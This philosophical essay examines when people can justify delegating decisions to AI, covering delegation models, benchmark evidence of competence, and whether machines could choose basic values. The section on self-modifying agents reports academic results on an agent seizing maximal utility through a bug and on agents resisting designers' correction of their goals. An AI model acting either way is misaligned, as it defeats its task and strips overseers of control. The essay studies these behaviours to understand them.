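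### Why limited delegation is easier

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with bets on rain. Alice again thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The machine will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she is convinced that it is much too cautious, because 60% means that it will certainly rain and 40% that it certainly won't. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains. Whatever its forecast, the machine would buy the ticket for less than 40p and refuse it for more than 60p, and so would Alice. At prices in between, the machine buys the ticket only when rain is coming. Alice therefore never does worse by letting the machine decide, although she thinks its probabilities are badly wrong.

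Suppose someone offers a ticket for 90p, with a full refund unless the machine's forecast is 60%. Alice would buy it, since she expects a refund half the time and a 10p profit otherwise. But when the forecast is 60%, the machine would value the ticket at only 60p and refuse it. By delegating this decision, Alice would give up an expected profit of 5p. So she can safely delegate ordinary bets on rain, but not every possible bet.

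Differences in values work the same way. Suppose a traveller would pay up to £30 to save an hour, but her booking software values an hour at £20. If one train is an hour faster and costs £25 more, the software will choose the slower train when she would have wanted the faster one. Both would choose the faster train if it cost £10 more, and the slower train if it cost £50 more. The traveller loses nothing from the software's values on routes where the price of saving an hour is never between £20 and £30, and she gains if the software has better information about delays than she does.

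Most human expertise is also limited to certain questions. The LessWrong essay *local trust* describes a weather forecaster who is slightly overconfident. Suppose you initially think there is a 40% chance of rain. Learning that she is 75% confident of rain would make you only 70% confident, but learning that she is *at least* 75% confident would make you 75% confident, because she is sometimes certain, and when she is certain she is always right. Letting her decide any simple bet on rain would be better than deciding without her forecast. Hearing the forecast and then deciding for yourself would be better still, so honest advice is again preferable to delegation when there is time for it.

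The theorem about values also concerns only whether Alice would be willing to delegate each problem, considered separately. It shows that, without near-perfect alignment, some possible problem will make her regret delegating. It does not show that giving a machine broad powers does more harm than good. The traveller could let the software make all her bookings and come out ahead over the year, even if it chose the wrong train twice. A rare bad choice matters little for train tickets but a great deal when the stakes are very high.

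### A worked example

Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which better information favors delegating and misalignment counts against it. A box contains a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take the payoff, or leave it closed and get nothing. The average payoff is 2, so if she decides alone, she opens it.

She could instead let Bob decide. Before he does, Bob learns one value that is not in the box. But he also has a private interest in the decision. Opening the box gives him either a bonus of 4 or a loss of 3, with equal probability, and Alice does not know which. The following table shows what Bob would do in each case, and what he would do if he shared Alice's values.

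| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob shares Alice's values | Bob gets a bonus of 4 | Bob pays a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves closed |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves closed | Opens | Leaves closed |
| **Alice's average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Bob is equally likely to rule out each value, so Alice's average payoff in each column is the sum of the averages for the boxes he opens, divided by three. If Bob shares her values, she gets (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or 2.33, so his information is worth 0.33 to her. With the bonus, he opens the box whatever he learns, so his information doesn't help her. With the cost, he is too cautious. Since the bonus and the cost are equally likely, Alice can expect 1.92 if she delegates, less than the 2.00 she gets alone.

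Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a score that subtracts successes from errors, so lower scores are better. Their printed sum of Bob's successes omits a 3 and an 8 that appear in their list of cases. Including them changes his score from −0.92 to −1.83, but Alice's −2.00 is still better.

If Bob's values had differed less from Alice's, with a bonus below 1 or a cost below 1.5, he would have made the same choices as someone who shared her values, and she would have got the full 2.33. But the investor's adviser could adjust the share he invested by any amount, so even a slight bias affected every decision. When there are only a few options, misalignment does harm only if it is large enough to change which one the machine picks.

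Better information could also make up for Bob's misalignment. Suppose he could see exactly what was in the box. With the bonus of 4, he would still leave it closed when it held −5, so Alice would average 3.67. With the cost of 3, he would open it when it held 8 and wouldn't care either way when it held 3. Even if he left it closed in that case, Alice's average across both the bonus and the cost would be 3.17, well above the 2.00 she gets alone.

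This works because Bob's interests mostly align with Alice's. Suppose he wanted her to lose as much as possible. With no information, he would leave the box closed, because opening it would benefit her on average, and she would get nothing. If he could see inside, he would open it only when it held −5, and she would lose 1.67 on average. Greater accuracy helps Alice when the agent's values are close enough to hers, but it lets an opponent do her more harm.

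### How reach changes the result

So far, Alice and Bob have faced the same box. But a machine may face problems that the person delegating to it never would. It may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, or enter high-stakes negotiations with other machines. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare how well the machine would do on its own problems with how well Alice would do on hers.

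In one example, Alice can open only three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed, so she averages 0.67 per box. Bob has the same values and information, but he can also open two more boxes, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.90 per box. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob for any fee below 1.23 per box, although they would disagree about how large the fee should be.

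Delegating to Bob can become the better choice if he can open boxes that Alice cannot. In the earlier example, he got her only 1.92, so she did better alone. But suppose half the boxes he came across were ones she could not open, and these always held 5. He would open them whether he had the bonus or the cost, and Alice's average would rise to 3.46.

A change in circumstances can turn a good delegation into a bad one. When Bob could see inside the box and had a bonus of 4, he got Alice an average of 3.67. If half the boxes he came across always held −3, he would open those too, because his bonus would outweigh the loss for him. Alice's average would fall to 0.33, far below what she gets alone. A company takes a similar risk when it tests a purchasing agent with a small budget and then gives it a large line of credit, because the earlier results don't show that delegating to the same software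 is still a good idea.

### What the models assume

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both Alice and the machine have consistent beliefs and preferences and always choose the option with the highest expected value. They accept that AI systems may not behave this way and might, for example, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently when the context changes. Herrmann and colleagues argue that their results are still informative, because if broad delegation is difficult with a rational agent whose reasoning is clear, it will be even harder with an opaque one. This argument is plausible for the theorem about every problem, but less convincing for the box example, where Alice has to predict how Bob's private interests will affect his choices. If his preferences changed from one box to the next, she could not work out her expected payoff in this way.

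The models also require Alice to assign probabilities to everything the machine might believe or value. If she gives no weight to the possibility that Bob wants her to lose, the calculation will leave out that risk. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could sometimes learn whether to delegate by trying both options and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm came to favour the better decision maker. They point out that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, so Alice would then need evidence of the machine's accuracy before delegating.

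Each model covers one decision at a time, so it excludes a machine that uses the money or influence it gains from one decision to affect the next. The models also have only one person delegating, so they do not show how to weigh the policyholders who gain from an insurer's software against those who lose. They count only the results of the decisions, the *Q* in Moor's test. The time Alice saves and the control she gives up belong to *R*, and she would have to add them separately.

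All of these calculations take the values of the person delegating as given. The adviser's bias is the distance from the share that is right for the investor, and the payoffs in the boxes count as gains or losses because of what Alice cares about. If her values changed, the same machine could become better or worse aligned with them. Alice can use the formulas to judge whether a machine would serve her values well enough, but not to decide which values to have.

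## How can we tell whether a machine decides well enough?

Alice could work out whether to delegate to Bob because she knew exactly what he would learn about the box. People who delegate to a real machine have to find out how well it decides. Moor held that this is an empirical question. No general argument about computers will settle how well a particular computer does a particular task, but people can gather evidence about it.

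This set him against both sides of a debate about AI. In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, because he thought all intelligent behaviour involved abilities that nobody could program. Moor thought neither side had the evidence, and wrote that for most kinds of decision it was still unknown whether computers would ever match people.

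Moor also warned against applying evidence about one task to another. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, rivalled the best human experts on certain families of molecules, but in most of chemistry it did no better than a novice. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only picked out the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Even if the computer is very good at sorting a staff list, that isn't evidence for or against laying anyone off.

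### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor proposed two main kinds of evidence that a machine is competent: the record of its past decisions and the justifications it gives for them. How much each kind matters depends on whether the standards for the decision are clear, meaning we can mark each decision right or wrong, or fuzzy, meaning we often can't.

Betting on horses has a clear standard, since the horse either wins or doesn't. We can judge a gambler by how often she picks winners, and it hardly matters whether she can explain her picks. The standard for grading essays is fuzzy. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can ask why each essay got the grade it did. Many decisions fall somewhere between these two.

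People can also inspect the program itself. Moor thought this useful in practice, because a program that performs well in general may still contain hidden bugs. He did not think it essential, since we judge other people's competence without looking inside their heads.

His example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Doctors often have to start treatment before anyone has identified the bacteria, and few of them specialise in infections. MYCIN took in laboratory results, allergies and the patient's kidney and liver function. It applied more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and could show the doctor how it had reached its advice. Experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment, so its record could never be completely clear. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations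 acceptable.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts accept one another's recommendations. MYCIN was well below their standard if they accept 95%, but at least as good as a specialist if they accept 70%. Moor's test requires this kind of comparison. When researchers compared MYCIN with people, it scored higher than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. But according to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), adding knowledge about a new area of infectious disease called for a new evaluation.

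### When people can check the answers

Even when the standards are clear, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. A program that labeled every scan cancer-free would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss every cancer. To judge the program, evaluators have to count missed cancers and false alarms separately, and someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

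The machine must also be unable to look up the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, from five dimensions to four.

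OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Two weaker systems failed the black string problem because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Each system had only one attempt at each problem. If we treat the 50 problems as a random sample of similar ones, Astra's true success rate could be from about 90% to nearly 100%.

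Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that experts who re-graded answers found broken evaluations among leading physics benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. If the experts' answers to four of 50 problems were wrong, a perfect machine would score 92%, and a machine that made the same mistakes as the experts would score 100%.

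In physics, people can settle such a dispute by redoing the calculation. The answer key may be wrong, but the right answer doesn't depend on who wrote the key, so the standard is clear.

Sometimes a person can check each of a machine's answers before using it, and then she may not need to know the machine's record. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can give even an untrusted AI system a task with a numerical result that is easy to verify. For instance, a company could accept a new delivery route from any program if it could confirm that the route was shorter and reached every customer. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, as frmsaul points out.

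### When experts disagree

The standards for judging a research plan are much less clear than those for judging a physics calculation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

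Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

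These percentages measure agreement, and no calculation can settle who is right when a model and a researcher disagree. A model with better judgement than the researchers would score lower whenever that judgement led it to disagree with them. Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Careful reading would prevent the misunderstandings, and experiments could test the expectations, but neither would show how much novelty should count.

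The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Experts with a week to read might agree more often. But the 77% figure is higher than it would be for research proposals in general, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs in which one proposal seemed clearly better.

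In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a much better result for AI. They gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with at least two experts per problem. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one processor. Claude Opus 5.5 used this computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

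Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in *TASTE*, which may explain part of the difference. But the tasks also differ in ways that make *TasteVal* easier to do well on and easier to score. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to give quick feedback, so a model that started with a poor idea could see the results and try something else. Its final score depended on how well its solution worked on unseen data, not on an expert's opinion of the plan. In *TASTE*, the models had to judge plans that nobody had carried out.

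So *TasteVal* provides a record for the part of research with fairly clear standards. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human communities, more because they failed to develop the same concrete approaches than because they missed the directions researchers were pursuing. This comparison has the same weakness as measuring agreement with experts, since it would count an agent's excellent experiment as a failure if nobody in the field had thought of it.

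Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that checking is always a matter of degree. He may be right about progress, but people also need to be able to recognise it. If a future model agreed with the researchers on 77% of the pairs in *TASTE*, people couldn't tell from that score whether the model was about as good as the researchers or much better and right in every case where it disagreed with them.

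### Average and worst-case reliability

High average accuracy can be enough when each mistake does little harm and doesn't affect other decisions, as with train bookings. It is less reassuring when one mistake spoils the whole job. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated, it will finish the job correctly only about 67% of the time.

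Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently 18 models could answer 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they met the strict standard for only 85.8% of families.

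The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and met the strict standard for 92.4% of families. It would have met the standard for only about 70% if its mistakes had been scattered at random, but most of them were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Other models were less consistent. Averaged across all 18, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and the rest from questions that it sometimes got wrong.

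These two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, a user can ask it three times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 93% of the time. Asking again won't help with a question the model always gets wrong, but testing may reveal what such questions have in common, so that people can answer those themselves. Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they rarely failed on the other three.

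People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question in each family to four people, who were right 90.8% of the time. This probably overstates how well people would do on such questions in general, because the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of the four solved. They did not ask anyone to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 85.8%. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results don't show how often a current model would fail at ordinary work.

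The pattern of mistakes is a better guide to what people should test. Across 19 types of question, the ones that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. An employer can reasonably assume that an accountant who passed difficult exams can count the chairs in a room, but the same assumption about a machine may be wrong. High scores on general tests also may not show that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

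### Do stated reasons explain a decision?

Moor thought that justifications could make up for an unclear record. He imagined a computer that defended its verdicts with detailed legal precedents, or even with "a superb philosophical theory of justice". Good reasons support a verdict no matter who thought of them. But Moor also wanted to use justifications to assess the computer's competence, which means predicting how well it will decide other cases. To help with that prediction, the reasons it gives need to be the ones that produced its decision.

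MYCIN met this condition because the rules that produced its advice also supplied its explanations. A language model has no such list of rules to consult. It generates a justification as it generates any other text, and the result can be persuasive without describing what led to the choice. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, as when a professor sincerely blames a low grade on an essay's weak argument but gave it because she was tired from reading 39 other essays that day.

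Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Someone who read only the working in those 42 responses would have thought that the model had succeeded. Most of the 132 failures came from small, fast models. The numbers are approximate because Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to classify the failures.

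One way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it mentions and see whether the decision changes. Baig and colleagues ran a similar test in *TASTE*. Each proposal responded to a research question, but the instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models' justifications suggested 42% of the time that the question had driven their choice. After Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, so the justifications had apparently identified a real cause of the mistakes. But the test covered only 18 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three more correct choices.

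Justifications can also show that a model scored well for a bad reason. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier choices, some models scored higher, but the justifications often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked. That shortcut would be useless for judging a new kind of proposal, so Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main benchmark.

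Other influences are unlikely to appear in a justification. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. A justification that discussed only the merits of the proposals would not reveal this effect. The researchers could detect it without knowing which proposal was better, because the order should make no difference.

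This kind of test is especially useful when the standards for a good decision are vague. A court could give a sentencing program the same case twice and change only the defendant's name. If the sentence changed, something would be wrong, even if lawyers disagreed about the right sentence. Passing would prove much less, since a program that gave everyone the maximum sentence would also pass.

### What the evidence can certify

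Records work best for decisions that people make often and can later mark right or wrong. The number of decisions they need depends on how rare failures have to be. If a machine fails with probability *p* each time, independently, its chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a machine fails in 1% of its decisions, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% after about 300 decisions. So 300 decisions without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure. A hospital could collect that many scans, but too few financial crises occur for a government to test a machine this way. The record also applies only to the system that produced it, working on similar cases. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital has to test the new one.

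Even when a machine has no useful track record, a justification can support a single decision, provided that a competent person can check the reasons. For example, a judge can look up the precedents that a program cites and see whether they support its conclusion, however the program found them. But the judge is then doing much of the work of deciding, so justifications make a stronger case for taking a machine's advice than for letting it decide alone. To justify delegation under fuzzy standards, people would also need evidence that the machine's reasons are sound across many cases and that irrelevant changes don't affect its decisions.

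For some decisions, neither kind of evidence is enough. Moor mentioned computers that help decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. Nobody has a record of such decisions in real nuclear wars, and a machine that does well in simulations may fail when the warning signs differ from the ones its designers imagined. The machine could justify its decision, but officers might have only minutes to examine the justification. Moor held that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless people have rigorously tested the computer's competence. When they can't test its competence, his view gives them no grounds for delegating the decision.

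## Why might basic values lie beyond the instrumental test?

Proper testing can remove Moor's objection to trusting an untested computer, but no amount of it would remove his objection to letting computers choose our basic values. A doctor can judge a treatment by whether the patient recovers, but she has no comparable test for a machine's conclusion that truth should matter more to us and relief from suffering less.

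### Two arguments for the limit

Moor defended the limit in a few lines, which contain two separate arguments. One starts from what basic values are:

1. Giving a machine the power to settle a decision is justified only if, judged by our basic values, this has better consequences than the alternatives.
2. By definition, there are no further values by which to judge our basic values.
3. To judge a choice of basic values by its consequences, we would need such further values.
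4. So nobody can justify delegating a choice of basic values in this way.

The other starts from what we want machines for:

1. We want computers to work for our ends.
2. A computer with the power to decide what our basic values should be could replace those ends with others.
3. So we should forbid computers to make such decisions.

Moor gave two examples of what the ban should prevent. A computer might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare, or treat inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning.

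The argument from definition applies to people as well as machines. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up scientific research for religious devotion, and whichever she chooses will become basic for her. If she asks which life would serve her basic values better, the answer depends on whether she uses the scientist's values or the believer's. Neither she nor a machine can apply the instrumental test to this choice. If that were a reason to forbid the choice, nobody would be allowed to make it, and Moor did not want to forbid people to change their values.

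The argument about our ends does apply to computers, though it would apply equally to a foreign government or a cult leader. But it is itself instrumental, because it rests on the delegation's likely results for the values we have now. The other argument seems to have ruled out judging the delegation in just this way.

The two arguments are compatible if we distinguish the merits of the new values from the effects of letting a machine choose them. We can't use the instrumental test to judge whether the machine's values would be better than ours, because we would have to assume one set or the other to compare them. But we can use it to judge whether letting the machine choose would serve our present values, since that is an ordinary question about consequences.

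### Why present values usually win

Suppose a society cares about happiness and understanding, both on Moor's list, but could weight them in two ways. Happiness-first values count a unit of happiness three times as much as a unit of understanding, and understanding-first values do the reverse. The society ends up with 8 units of happiness and 4 of understanding if happiness-first values guide it, and with 4 of happiness and 8 of understanding if understanding-first values do.

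| | Happiness-first world | Understanding-first world |
|---|---|---|
| **Score by happiness-first values** | 3 × 8 + 4 = 28 | 3 × 4 + 8 = 20 |
| **Score by understanding-first values** | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 | 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 |

Judged by either set of values, the world those values would produce is better. Adding up the columns gives a tie at 48, but only because the two sets happen to use scales of the same size. Doubling both understanding-first weights would not change how those values rank the worlds, but the understanding-first world would then win by 76 to 68. Somebody has to decide how much each set should count, which is another decision about values.

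The pattern is general. Let $w_A$ be the best available world according to values *A*, let $w_B$ be the best according to values *B*, and let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the scores that each set of values gives. Then

$$V_A(w_A) \ge V_A(w_B) \quad \text{and} \quad V_B(w_B) \ge V_B(w_A)$$

This assumes that people's values don't affect which worlds they can reach or how good they are at reaching them. If a machine with understanding-first values were capable enough to produce 10 units of happiness and 12 of understanding, happiness-first people would score the result at 42 and prefer it to the 28 they could reach themselves. But they would do at least as well if the machine used the same ability to serve their priorities, so its skill is a reason to give it work but not to let it choose the priorities.

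People can also serve some values better by not holding them. A woman who cares only about her own happiness may be lonely, and would be happier if she came to care about her friends for their own sake. Her present values therefore give her a reason to replace them.

It might seem fairer to score each set of values by how well the resulting world would satisfy it. Under that rule, though, the winner would be a set of values that anything at all would satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved this for artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. At each step, such an agent gets a score from 0 to 1 from its utility function, a rule that rates how well things are going. It discounts later scores by a factor γ, which is less than 1. An agent that judges the future by the values it will have then, which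 Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\right]$$

A "realistic" agent foresees how changing its goals would change its behaviour, and judges the future by the values it has now:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\right]$$

Here *t* is the present step, $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step *k*. The hedonistic agent can reach the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), by adopting a utility function that always returns 1.

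In one of their examples, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug in the program lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step by playing properly, for a total of 5. Typing the command would raise its total to 10 by the new utility function. By the original function, the total might be only 1, because an agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to win. The hedonistic agent types the command and the realistic agent does not.

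Everitt and colleagues also proved that a realistic agent that starts by acting optimally will remain optimal as judged by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion about agents that rewrite themselves only when they expect a strict improvement.

People face the same choice when they judge institutions. A government that rated its schools by how satisfied their graduates were could get high ratings by teaching children to be satisfied with anything. Using its present values instead would avoid this problem but may preserve any mistakes in those values. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with realistic agents. If designers give an agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist.

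### Is it irrational to give up a value?

An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue it. For this reason, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists preserving one's goals among the aims that agents with very different goals tend to share. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. For example, a student might want to be a doctor until March, then lose interest and stop studying. She studied for as long as she had the goal, so she never failed to take the necessary means to a goal she had at the time.

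A familiar counterexample is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, which he would surely refuse because he doesn't want to cause anyone's death. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that someone who believes killing is wrong might have a reason not to acquire a desire that would lead him to kill. But they argue that this reason comes from a moral belief, so it can't show that every rational agent must protect its goals.

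Their argument is less convincing for delegation, because people delegate while they still hold their old values. If a society gives a machine the power on Monday to change the society's values on Friday, it still cares on Monday about what it is putting at risk. In any case, Moor needed to show only that people who care about human welfare have a good reason not to let a machine replace that concern with something else, which is a weaker claim than that abandoning a value is irrational.

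A ban on such decisions would not guarantee that our values stayed the same. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that an agent that avoids every action it expects to change its goals could still change them by mistake, because no agent can predict the world perfectly. People could lose a value in the same way, as a side effect of delegating other decisions.

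### Judging values by how they fit together

Even if no further values lie behind our basic ones, we can compare the basic ones with each other and with our opinions about particular cases. Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other until they agree. In the narrow form, she only makes the views she began with more coherent. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics, and she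 may end up with very different views.

Suppose a nurse thinks happiness is the only basic value. A dying man asks her whether his son has arrived safely, and she knows the son was killed on the way. A lie would let the man die happier and nobody would find out, but she judges that lying would be wrong. She could dismiss this judgement as squeamishness, or conclude that truth matters for its own sake. If she thinks through many such cases and reaches the second conclusion, she has a reason to change her basic values, and she found it without appealing to a more basic value.

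So Moor's argument from definition rules out only instrumental justification for a choice of basic values. Coherence is a different kind of justification, so the argument does not show that such a choice is beyond all justification. Moor could reply that the nurse is still relying on her own values when she tries to make her views consistent, because consistency is a standard of good reasoning. His example of a computer that approves of inconsistency suggests that he counted such standards among our ultimate norms.

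Coherence also leaves a lot undecided, since a person could consistently hold either set of values in the table. Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a coherent set of moral beliefs could still be fiction, because someone certain that random killing is a duty might adjust all his other beliefs to fit. Defenders compare him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose findings would be unreasonable even if he appeared to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but other scientists can confront a creationist with fossils, and it is less clear what would count as similar evidence in ethics.

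The order in which people consider cases can also affect their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The AI models in *TASTE* had a similar weakness when researchers swapped the order of two proposals.

Reflective equilibrium gives a reason to treat a machine differently from the person whose values are in question. Even an elegant principle changes nothing until the person reflecting accepts it. A machine could find cases that the nurse's theory handles badly, or suggest principles she had never considered. But if she adopted the machine's conclusion without being convinced, her judgements and principles would still conflict. The method therefore supports taking a machine's advice about basic values, but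 not letting it settle them.

### Could there be a further standard?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the premise that there is nothing further by which to judge our basic values is false, or at least does not follow from the definition of basic values. By definition, a person's basic values don't rest on any of her other values, but they could still be mistaken. In the same way, her most basic beliefs about the stars may rest on no other beliefs and still be false.

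The philosopher David Hume held the opposite view, that reason is the slave of the passions. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* summarizes his claim as saying that nobody can ever derive a passion rationally. On this view, people can reason about how to get what they want, but not about what to ultimately want. Moor's premise fits Hume's view well.

However, even the instrumental test relies on something other than wants. Rationalist philosophers point out that the rule "take the means to your ends" is supposed to bind us whatever our ends are, so its authority can't depend on any particular desire. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) discusses a more ambitious argument, that we have reasons to take the means to our ends only if those ends are worth pursuing.

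Suppose a man's deepest wish is to destroy every library in the world, and a machine could do it efficiently. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, desire-based theories imply that a madman ought to intend the means to his mad end, while value-based theories presumably do not. Moor's conclusions fit a value-based theory better. He wrote that there would be a "moral and prudential" case for letting computers drive if this saved many lives. The moral part of that case depends on saving lives being worthwhile, not just wanted. So Moor relied on the judgement that our basic values are good, which his test could not support.

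Moor's best reply to the realist is that a standard is useful only if people can consult it. An engineer can check a thermometer against the freezing point of water. Two people who disagree about which values are correct have no such agreed standard, and each will check the other's claims against moral judgements they already hold. A realist can accept this and still conclude that we should look harder for one, perhaps with help from machines. If there are moral truths, a society that refuses to question its basic values may be preserving an error.

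### Wanting to have different values

The example of happiness and understanding assumed that people want to keep the values they have, but sometimes they don't. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in their capacity to care about which desires move them. Course notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order one. A second-order *volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, in order to understand them, has a second-order desire but no such volition, because he doesn't want to take the drug. An unwilling addict has the craving but wants it not to control him.

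People can take the same attitude to their values. A man who cares more about his status than about his children may wish he had the opposite priorities. If that wish is the standard, he should change his values.

Moor could reply that the man already has the value he wants to live by. If he thinks his children matter more, the change would only bring his motives into line with that belief. Dennis describes a similar hierarchy for machines. A system with the higher aim of serving humanity could stop making paper clips once there were enough and make something else. Its lower goal would change, but its highest aim would stay fixed. Adding more levels only moves the fixed aim higher, and the Pomona College notes raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second level.

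Second-order desires also aren't always better than the desires they condemn. A guard at a prison camp might pity the prisoners and wish that he didn't. Knobe (2024) challenges the special status of second-order desires in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starting from the common intuition that an addict's craving is not part of her true self when she wishes she didn't have it. The philosopher Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles shift their emphasis to which of these higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. But the guard could identify wholeheartedly with his wish to feel no pity, and this would show only which values are really his, not whether he should have them.

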